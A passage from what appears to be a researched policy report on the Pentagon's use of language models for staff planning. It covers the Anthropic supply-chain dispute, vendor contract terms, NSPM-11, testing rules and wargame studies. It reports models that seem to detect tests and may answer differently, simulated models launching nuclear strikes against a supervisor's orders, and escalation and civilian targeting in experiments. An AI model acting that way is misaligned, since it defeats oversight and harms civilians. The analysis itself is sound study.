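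He could say so because of the Washington case. In April the appeals court had weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the designation the court left in force stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the opinion as holding that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

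On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and no decision appears to be public as of early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

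The ban has not ended all dealings between the company and the government. Amodei discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with White House officials in April, and Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. She took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. It may also just show that officials had different aims.

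### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it soon published extracts. The extracts allow use "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI also named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's prohibitions.

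Anthropic prohibited autonomous warfare outright, whereas OpenAI's published clause bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI's limit therefore depends on the government's own rules. OpenAI has argued that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, which would matter now that Trump has ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The company later added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safety software and restricted the models to cloud servers, which gives it some technical influence that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov.

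In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He runs a direct competitor and wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, so his remark is weak evidence about how OpenAI's safeguards perform. The published extracts from the contract are not strong evidence either, because outsiders cannot read the rest.

Less is known about the other two. Press accounts from February say that xAI, the developer of Grok, accepted all lawful uses on classified systems, and they mention no exceptions. Accounts from April describe a Google agreement that permits any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google would also help adjust its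 safety filters at the government's request. "Not intended for" is weaker than "shall not be used for", and a court might treat it as a statement of purpose that is not binding on its own.

None of the published or reported terms sets a standard for planning, such as how accurate a draft estimate must be or whether a staff may rely on a model's prediction of what the enemy will do. A headquarters that uses all three products would find little in the contracts to help it decide which one to trust about the ford.

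### The supplier provisions of NSPM-11

Trump's June memorandum turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording does not make clear whether a company could also shut down a system with approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that it could, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

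The rule is about what a supplier can do. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers could still switch it off even after promising never to, so on a strict reading it would have to install the model on computers it does not control. Judge Lin described Claude Gov as already working that way, so the arrangement that Michael called an unacceptable threat appears to have met the technical part of the later rule.

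NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" or mention usage policies or refusals. An agency might argue that a model which declines a lawful request "prevents use". It might also argue that the model is not "steerable". The memorandum requires this quality too, and defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. A supplier could answer that the government knew about the refusals when it accepted the model, so nobody had prevented or degraded anything.

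Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants the contract. The rule extends to subcontractors, which matters for staff software because the model developer is often a subcontractor to a company such as Palantir. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern or how a company can dispute the finding. It states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, though a supplier could still rely on its contract, a statute or the Constitution, as Anthropic did.

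The head of an agency may waive termination for up to a year where national security requires it, such as for an urgent operation, testing or the exchange of threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The text does not prevent a new waiver when the first one expires. A command that relied heavily on a banned model could therefore keep it for a time, but would have to plan around an expiry date set in Washington.

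The memorandum also gave agencies until early October to change their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The White House blames earlier policy for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Agencies can replace a model more easily when they have several available, but they still depend on the platform through which officers reach the models, such as Palantir's Maven.

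### Who should decide

The argument for government control begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If a use of force is lawful and the chain of command has approved it, a supplier's disagreement seems a poor reason to stop it. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. A brigade that must cross a river by dawn cannot wait for a company's lawyers to interpret a usage policy. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that the August decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, since officers using four models under four policies would have to remember what each policy forbade.

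Anthropic's limits were known in advance, however, so a commander could plan around them, and the company could not enforce them during an operation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs. This argument answers the fear of a veto well, but it answers the fear of dependence less well, because the Pentagon already had Claude in its systems and gave itself 180 days to remove it. The democratic argument supports limits set by Congress at least as well as it supports letting contract negotiators decide what limits, if any, apply.

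Suppliers have the advantage of knowing the product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer usually learns of a fault before its customers do. Lawfulness is also a weak standard for planning software, since neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 requires anyone to test a program that drafts plans. The brigade could lawfully plan its crossing with a model that nobody had tested on a map, and an "any lawful use" clause would permit it. Without the supplier's limits, only the government's internal rules are left to fill the gap. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, doubts they will, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to legal and constitutional protections.

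But a developer that cannot see military prompts does not know much about how a headquarters uses its model. The Pentagon and the cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model themselves before approving it for operations. A developer that knows of a fault also has a better reason to issue a warning than to impose a ban. Similarly, an engine maker states the load it has tested, and an army may decide to exceed that load in an emergency. Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have helped the brigade either, because a rule against autonomous warfare does not stop a model from dropping the word "probably".

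Supplier limits are also fragile. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. The estimate comes from a lawsuit in which a large loss helped Anthropic's case, but few smaller suppliers would risk even a fraction of that amount. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

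A better contract would separate what a model can do from what the government may do with it. The supplier would disclose the tasks it had tested, the faults it knew of and the kinds of request the model refuses. The government would decide on the use, and a named official would accept the risk of going beyond the tested tasks. This would settle most disagreements about reliability, but not a moral objection such as Anthropic's to mass surveillance. A company with such an objection needs to be able to turn down the business without losing its other customers. The two courts have differed on how far the law protects a company that does this.

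### What a planning staff has to allow for

A headquarters can lose a model for reasons unrelated to planning. Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned staff work, but the removal order covered all Pentagon systems and networks, including any planning tool that ran on Claude. Contractors may also drop a model out of caution. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely.

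Palantir's technology chief said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, but a supplier's software can keep running after a change of model and still give different answers. If the switch happened on the Tuesday of the river example, the new model would build courses of action on estimates the old one had drafted. A log of model versions, a set of test problems and officers who can plan without the tool would help the staff handle the change.

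Refusals differ between models and between versions of the same model. Suppose the operations officer asks how to deal with the four suspected guns. One model returns a ranked list, another refuses, and a third writes three sensible paragraphs on countering artillery without mentioning any of the four positions. The refusal delays the officer by a few minutes, but the vague answer is worse because a busy officer may take it for a complete one. A refusal can be harder to notice when an agent has passed the question to a second model, because the final summary may simply contain one option fewer. The software should therefore show and log every refusal, and the staff should find out which requests each model refuses before they need the answers.

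Requiring approval for model changes can also delay safety fixes. Suppose the supplier finds that its model tends to drop words such as "probably" from summaries, and trains a corrected version. Under NSPM-11 this would probably count as a material modification, so the supplier could not install it without approval. The rule protects the brigade from an unannounced change two days before an operation, but it also leaves the staff working with a known fault until the correction is approved. The memorandum does not specify who must approve it or set a deadline. Contracts should therefore require the supplier to warn users immediately, since a warning does not change the model. A notice on Monday evening that summaries might omit expressions of doubt would have given the brigade's staff a reason to open the engineer's report.

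## What testing is required before use, and what has been done

Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official must sign an authority to operate, a written acceptance of its security risk. The official can sign one for a tool that generates courses of action even if nobody has checked any of its output. Test and evaluation is supposed to determine whether the advice is good, but the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI does not cover language models.

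### What security approval covers

For AI, the officials who sign are supposed to consult the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). It covers every AI system run by the department or by a contractor on its behalf. It deals with keeping information from people not cleared to see it, preventing tampering, and keeping the system available. Most of it is advice. Organisations set their own tolerance for risk and pick the safeguards they consider feasible, but they must record any deviations in a security plan and track the resulting weaknesses until they are fixed.

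The guide "does not establish AI system performance expectations" and leaves those to the Pentagon AI office's Responsible AI Toolkit and to the individual parts of the department.

Suppose the brigade's planning tool goes through this process. Assessors confirm that secret documents stay on the secret network, that the installed model is the one the supplier delivered, and that instructions hidden in a document cannot take control of the model. The tool passes but still drops the word "probably" from the engineer's report on the ford. None of these safeguards has failed, because an authorised user asked an approved model about a genuine report.

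The two kinds of check overlap. An enemy who adds a false report about the ford to the document library both breaches the tool's security and ruins its advice, and a good security test would look for that. The official who signs may also consider test results, but the guide sets no limit on wrong answers.

Security approval is also getting faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new requirement for mandatory timelines when officials decide whether to approve cloud-hosted software. The January 2026 strategy also calls for departments to accept one another's approvals. Together, these changes could let a tool move from one command to the next within weeks. Sharing security evidence is fairly safe because the software and the type of network stay the same. Evidence about the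 tool's advice transfers less well because a supply staff and a tank brigade ask different questions.

### The testing manuals

Military testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system does what its designers intended, usually while the supplier can still fix it. In operational testing, ordinary users try it under realistic conditions.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first stage and offers guidance that project teams may adapt. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for the second. The manual applies to the whole department, including the combatant commands, for AI-enabled systems bought through the regular acquisition system or through some special arrangements, such as those for missile defence.

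Those procedures would suit a planning tool well. Testers must keep a set of test cases that the developer never sees and that allows for false or mistaken inputs. They must study the users as well as the software, including whether users can predict what it will do and notice when it behaves strangely. The programme manager must specify in writing, in advance, which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if the current one performs badly.

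However, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types". This excludes language models because they are generative AI, and also because developers commonly refine them with reinforcement learning. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies mature, but no such update appears to be public. Yet the manual already defines "hallucination" as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and requires test plans to account for it.

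The exclusion does not exempt a planning tool from all operational testing. The manual implements a wider rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), which covers systems and services bought through regular and non-standard routes, according to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). In Maven, for example, which is becoming a programme of record, the AI manual would apply to the part that finds vehicles in drone footage, but testers would have only the general rule for a language model that writes up the findings. When a headquarters starts using the GenAI.mil portal for planning, it has not bought anything, so no project team has an obvious reason to test the portal for that purpose.

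The AI office has also issued guidance on generative AI. The cybersecurity guide refers to two of the office's memoranda, *Interim Guidance on Use of Generative AI* and *Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative AI*, as policies to read alongside it. Such guidance can help a careful headquarters write its own test, but it does not replace the missing procedures. By contrast, the Pentagon has kept issuing cybersecurity rules that prescribe what testers do. Under Secretary Emil Michael approved the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) in February.

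### Deadlines in law and in NSPM-11

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and a period after which each model needs revalidating. The Pentagon must then use it to assess every "major" AI system.

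A system counts as major if it is connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, has at least 500 users a year in the department, and supports military operations, training, planning or office functions. GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million users in June, 3,000 times the minimum. Maven meets the threshold too. Thunderforge may not, since a command's planning team might have only a few dozen members. It could also be exempt because Congress excluded systems still in development or testing and not yet deployed for operational use. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses, could have few users. The threshold is a sensible way to keep the workload manageable, but the number of users is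 a poor measure of how much harm a bad answer could do.

The section also lets the Pentagon field a system before assessing it, as long as the assessment is done by 2028. Congress set no minimum level of performance and did not specify what happens to a system that does badly. Basumallik and colleagues accept that a numerical minimum written into law might soon be out of date, but they consider the timetable slow when developers release new frontier models many times a year.

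A companion provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide security policy on threats such as model tampering, data leaks and hostile instructions hidden in inputs. It also calls for testing and auditing standards, but only to protect systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. It does not cover errors a model makes without interference, such as dropping the word "probably".

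NSPM-11, the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), set shorter deadlines. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI, with the Pentagon acting through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Officials also had 90 days to draw up a plan for computing facilities, which should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money. To test planning software, such a range would need old exercises and umpires' records more than land.

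| Due | Product | Required by | Publicly confirmed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Team to assess AI models | Section 1533 | No |
| 16 June 2026 | AI cybersecurity policy | Section 1512 | No |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on AI security | Section 1512 | No |
| 3 September 2026 | Computing plan, including a test range | NSPM-11 | No |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard test methods, for White House review | NSPM-11 | No |
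| 1 January 2027 | Organisations to lead on each area of AI use | Section 1533 | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework | Section 1533 | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of all major systems | Section 1533 | Not yet due |

The five entries marked "No" do not show that anyone missed a deadline. The security report goes to congressional committees, and the test methods go to two White House officials, who review them before any publication. Parts may be classified. But Congress required a briefing within 30 days of the assessment team's creation, so members of the armed services committees should already know whether the Pentagon created the team on time.

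Giving the NSA responsibility for test methods makes sense for security, but less clearly for judging the quality of plans. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, although its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The NSA's tests might show that a model resists tampering, but judging whether it can choose a crossing site requires people who have planned crossings. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so someone still has to specify what a planning tool is required to do.

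However, Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that another section of the defence act creates an alternative test path for new software programmes to "enhance agility". Kraus expects that the Pentagon's appetite for risk could make the assessment framework less safety-oriented in practice than its text suggests.

### House proposals on incidents and fast deployment

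In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed three further changes in its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. They are not law, and their wording may have changed since.

One draft would require the Pentagon to update its policies for AI that supports or materially influences decisions about the use of force. It lists software for "operational planning" as well as for developing targets. The policy would have to match requirements for operational testing and training to the risk of the mission, and include procedures for fielding software quickly after a significant change to its model or data. This would apply to the brigade's tool more directly than Directive 3000.09's testing clause does, though a supplier could still argue that choosing where to ford a river is not a decision about the use of force.

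The second would write the Pentagon's 30-day target into law for shared AI platforms such as GenAI.mil. The AI office would standardise the onboarding of models, reuse earlier security approvals and keep a register of each system's version history and performance. A planning staff could use the register to check whether the model had changed since its last exercise. The subcommittee added that fast deployment must comply with all applicable test rules, but this offers limited protection while the main AI testing manual excludes generative AI. The AI office would also report to Congress each year on its progress towards the 30-day target. The metrics specified in the draft measure how long evaluation and deployment take, but not how accurate the models are.

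The third proposal is a department-wide reporting system for AI incidents. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, material loss of mission performance, and near misses in which an AI system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The reporting system would emphasise reporting without punishment, protect people who report in good faith, and give investigators access to logs. In the most serious cases, which need a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that a fix was in place before anyone could continue using the AI system.

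An incident system for advisory software depends on people recognising that the advice was at fault, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence that the tools work well. For example, a language model might drop the word "probably" from an estimate that tanks can cross a ford. If an engineer noticed the omission, the brigade could report a near miss, and another brigade might then check its own estimates. But if nobody noticed and the tanks got stuck, the staff might blame the rain and not report the error.

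### Why a language model is hard to test

An engineer can test vehicle-recognition software by running it on 10,000 labelled photographs and counting the mistakes. A planning tool cannot be tested this way, because officers can type anything into it and a request for three ways across a river has many acceptable answers and even more bad ones. Experienced planners can grade the results, but two good planners may prefer different plans, and the same plan may get different results from one wargame to the next.

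Some parts of a tool's output can still be scored objectively. A tester can check whether a summary kept the order to preserve the road bridge, whether the floating bridge can carry a tank, and whether the timings add up. These checks are worth running first because they take little effort and the failures are clear, but a tool that passes them may still recommend the wrong crossing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical measures of an AI component may not correlate directly with operational performance, so it wants testers to keep revising their measures.

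A model's answers vary, so one good answer is little evidence that the model is reliable. Agents are harder to test because errors can accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step task without error only about 90% of the time. Its results would look excellent if each step were tested separately, so testers also have to run whole tasks, which takes longer and makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

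The system also keeps changing, and any new model, document or standing instruction can alter its answers. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research office, describes the tools and methods for assessing AI as still emerging and the models as still evolving.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported model outputs, produced in the middle of a safety test, that described the situation as seemingly artificial. The US Army sets many of its exercises in invented countries such as Atropia, and a model trained on text about Atropia could infer that the scenario is an exercise. Its answers might then be more or less careful than they would be in a war. No public study appears to have measured this for military planning. One partial remedy is to test the tool on old staff problems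 with their original place names. Another is to grade its answers to a random sample of officers' real requests after the fact, since those requests don't look like a test.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers can agree on what counts as a failure, such as a summary that drops a word and so changes a report's meaning. If they give the tool 300 independent summarising tasks and find no failures, they still cannot conclude that it does not make this mistake.

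If the tool fails on a fraction p of such tasks, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p above which this chance is less than 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, so if the headquarters makes 500 such requests a day, the test result is still consistent with five failures a day.

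| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures possible at 500 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 50 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every two days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 20 days |

The 1% figure is an upper bound, so the true failure rate could be far lower or even zero. How much that bound matters depends on the type of failure. Five lost warnings a day would matter far more than five clumsy sentences. If the 300 trials contain a single failure, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

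The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Running thirty problems ten times each does not produce 300 independent trials, because a tool that mishandles a problem once will probably mishandle it again. The problems must also resemble the real work, since 300 clean summaries of training manuals are little evidence of how well the tool summarizes engineers' reports. If graders catch only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials support a ceiling of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

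When the supplier replaces the model, testing has to start again, because the first 300 trials measured only the old model's failure rate. Pooling them with 300 clean trials of the new model would appear to halve the ceiling on the failure rate to 0.5%, but this assumes that both models fail equally often, which the second test is meant to check. Testing also has to start again when the task changes, because 300 clean summaries don't show how often a tool fails at choosing crossing sites.

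Small changes may justify a shorter test if engineers can show why the old results still apply. Rerunning the old test problems is also a quick way to catch new faults, provided the supplier has not tuned the model to do well on them. That is one reason the manual requires testers to keep some cases hidden from the developer.

The time needed for grading limits how many trials are practical. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each summary against its sources, 300 trials take 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. That is feasible for one task under a 30-day target, but not for every task that staffs perform with a general chatbot, or for the 30,000 trials in the last row of the table, which would take one officer about five years.

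### What auditors have found

The available audit findings are mostly about people and policy. They show how much testing the Pentagon can oversee, but they do not include error rates for planning tools.

The Pentagon's operational test office oversees the tests that the armed services' own test agencies carry out. Everstine's *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office* reports that on 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a significant cut in the office's size. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* gives the new limits as 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of systems to the armed forces. The smaller office may still do what the law requires, and the service test agencies can still run tests.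 But the office also issued the AI testing manual, so fewer people are available to write the missing procedures for generative AI.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 act later barred the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber "red teams" without first giving Congress a certification. These teams attack systems to find weaknesses and support operational tests. The restriction doesn't cover the people who would check whether a plan makes sense.

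The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. The office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GenAI.mil had opened two months earlier for a potential three million users. The unfilled posts don't prove that oversight failed, since contractors or other offices may have done some of the work. But the cybersecurity guide and the testing manual both refer readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for questions they leave open, and someone has to keep that guidance current and help hundreds of teams apply it.

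In a broader review of weapons testing policy, GAO made 13 recommendations. It wanted the Pentagon to involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds and collect users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but GAO stands by all 13. The review was not about language models, but testing in rounds suits software that changes every month far better than one large test at the end.

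The Pentagon's inspector general does not appear to have published a report on language-model planning tools, and neither the operational test office nor GAO appears to have published test results for one. Results may exist on classified networks. Until someone releases at least a summary, outsiders cannot tell whether a tool passed a demanding test or was never tested.

### Speed against assurance

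In Hegseth's January strategy, the Department of War calls for weighing risks as if the country were at war, and says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. This argument for speed is stronger than it may look. An army that spends a year testing a model ends up with a year-old model, and a newer one might have made fewer mistakes. Staffs without the tool also make mistakes, and they work more slowly. Officers who cannot get an approved model may turn to an unapproved one. Congress evidently shares that worry, since the report it ordered on AI security must cover unauthorised software.

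Use can also reveal faults that testing misses. With 1.5 million people on one platform, an odd behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear quickly. Testing is also not always the cause of delay. Kraus listed xAI among the suppliers when describing GenAI.mil's December 2025 launch, but xAI's Grok was not added until 31 August 2026, in an integration Vincent called long-anticipated. The public record does not show how much of that time was spent on testing, contracts or engineering, so the whole delay cannot be attributed to testing.

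One reason to test a language model before use is that a fault in a widely shared model affects every headquarters that uses it, and officers who check one another's work with the same model may all miss it. Tests of a text-writing tool also cost little by military standards. A trial of an armed drone needs a range and safety crews, whereas a text-writing tool can make hundreds of errors in an office without hurting anyone. A commander who knows from testing that a tool omits one warning in fifty can assign someone to check warnings, instead of having to check all of the tool's output or trust all of it.

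Fielding a system first and fixing it later works best when mistakes come to light quickly. If a chatbot fills in a travel form incorrectly, the finance office sends it back within days. But most war plans are never carried out, so nobody finds out if, for example, a planned river crossing was too deep to ford. Years of satisfied users are therefore little evidence that a system plans well, and the argument for fielding first is weakest for the planning work in which a mistake would do the most harm.

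This favours adopting the same model at different speeds for different uses. The AI office could release a new model within 30 days for summaries and routine drafting while planning staffs kept the previous version. Testers would run both on the same hidden set of exercise problems, with graders who did not know which model had written which plan. If the new model did at least as well, the staffs would switch. If it did worse on one task, such as carrying doubts from a report into an estimate, the staffs could adopt it for everything else. The Pentagon would need some extra computing and a few weeks of experienced officers' time for each model, and the officers are probably harder to find than the computing.

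## Experiments on the models alone

Official test results for planning tools do not appear to be public, so most evidence about the models' advice comes from researchers who test models without a staff. A researcher writes a scenario, has a model choose an action or draft a document, repeats this many times and counts the results. Early experiments mostly put models in charge of countries. A large public test of ordinary staff work did not come until October 2026.

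### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and three co-authors built a game in which eight copies of one model each governed a country. They ran it with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Some games began in peace, and others began after an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, every copy explained its reasoning in up to 250 words and chose its actions, and a separate language model described what followed. The researchers told the copies that their actions would have real consequences.

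Peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones. But every model escalated early on, and most occasionally chose serious violence or nuclear attack, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues add in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

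The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with humans in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, very sensitive to the framing of the scenario, and poor at distinguishing between kinds of opponent. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Also in 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions.

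Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory developed COA-GPT, a system much closer to a planning aid, which used GPT-4 Turbo to write courses of action. The prompt contained the mission, the forces, the terrain and relevant military doctrine, so the model needed no retraining. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, note that the commander could supply the mission as text or as an image. The model wrote candidate plans within seconds. A simulation built on the computer game StarCraft II ran and scored each plan, and the commander could have the model revise the plan by commenting in ordinary language.

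For the river crossing, a commander might read the ford option and type "keep one company back to guard the town bridge". The model would rewrite the orders, and the simulation would show whether the smaller force still reached the high ground. This loop is sensible, but the score's reliability depends on the simulation's accuracy. If the map wrongly treats the ford as passable, a plan that uses it will score well every time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *WARBENCH* that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can reproduce old mistakes about attrition.

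Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5, and reported similar escalation results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*. In their simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### Legal risk and harm to civilians

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the code of Rivera and colleagues to study targeting. Six anonymous countries, all run by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. A dual-use target, such as a railway station or power plant, serves both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, split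 equally between the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East.

The Civilian Target Rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian sites per simulation. Any value above zero means that at least one strike violated the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. The Dual-use Target Rate counts strikes on dual-use sites in the same way. These strikes may be lawful, but someone has to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians.

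To measure severity, Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value (SNCV), the average number of civilian deaths in three comparable attacks from a database of real conflicts. A bridge on a supply route has a value of 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210. Mean SNCV is the average over all the dual-use and civilian strikes a model chose, so one bridge and one railway station give 17.5. Max SNCV is the highest value in each simulation, averaged across simulations.

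| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Civilian Target Rate | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use Target Rate | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The Civilian Target Rate was significantly higher for Llama than for Gemini, but the small differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. All three models accepted more civilian harm as the war went on, which a single-question test would have missed.

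Six countries taking three actions per turn for 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. As a baseline, a program choosing at random would strike civilian sites about 42 times, and Llama did so between three and four times. The models therefore avoided these targets most of the time, but not reliably enough to do without a lawyer's review. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of options may have encouraged aggression, because half of them were strikes. The list was also unrealistic, since a competent staff would never include a refugee camp as an option.

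Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 anonymised engagements from wars since 1945, each annotated by experts in military law. Their compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendation respects. The leading closed models mostly complied, but small models that a unit could run on its own hardware had violation rates approaching 70%. Compressing the models or hiding parts of the intelligence made their decisions much worse. Asking a model to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations, whereas Xu and colleagues found no such reduction in escalation. Reasoning may help more when there is a known rule to recall.

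In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and found what they call critical gaps. A test of this kind checks whether a model knows a rule or refuses a bad request, but not whether it would notice the rule on page 140 of an order.

### Nuclear crises and foreign policy

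Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number up to 1,000 to measure escalation, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

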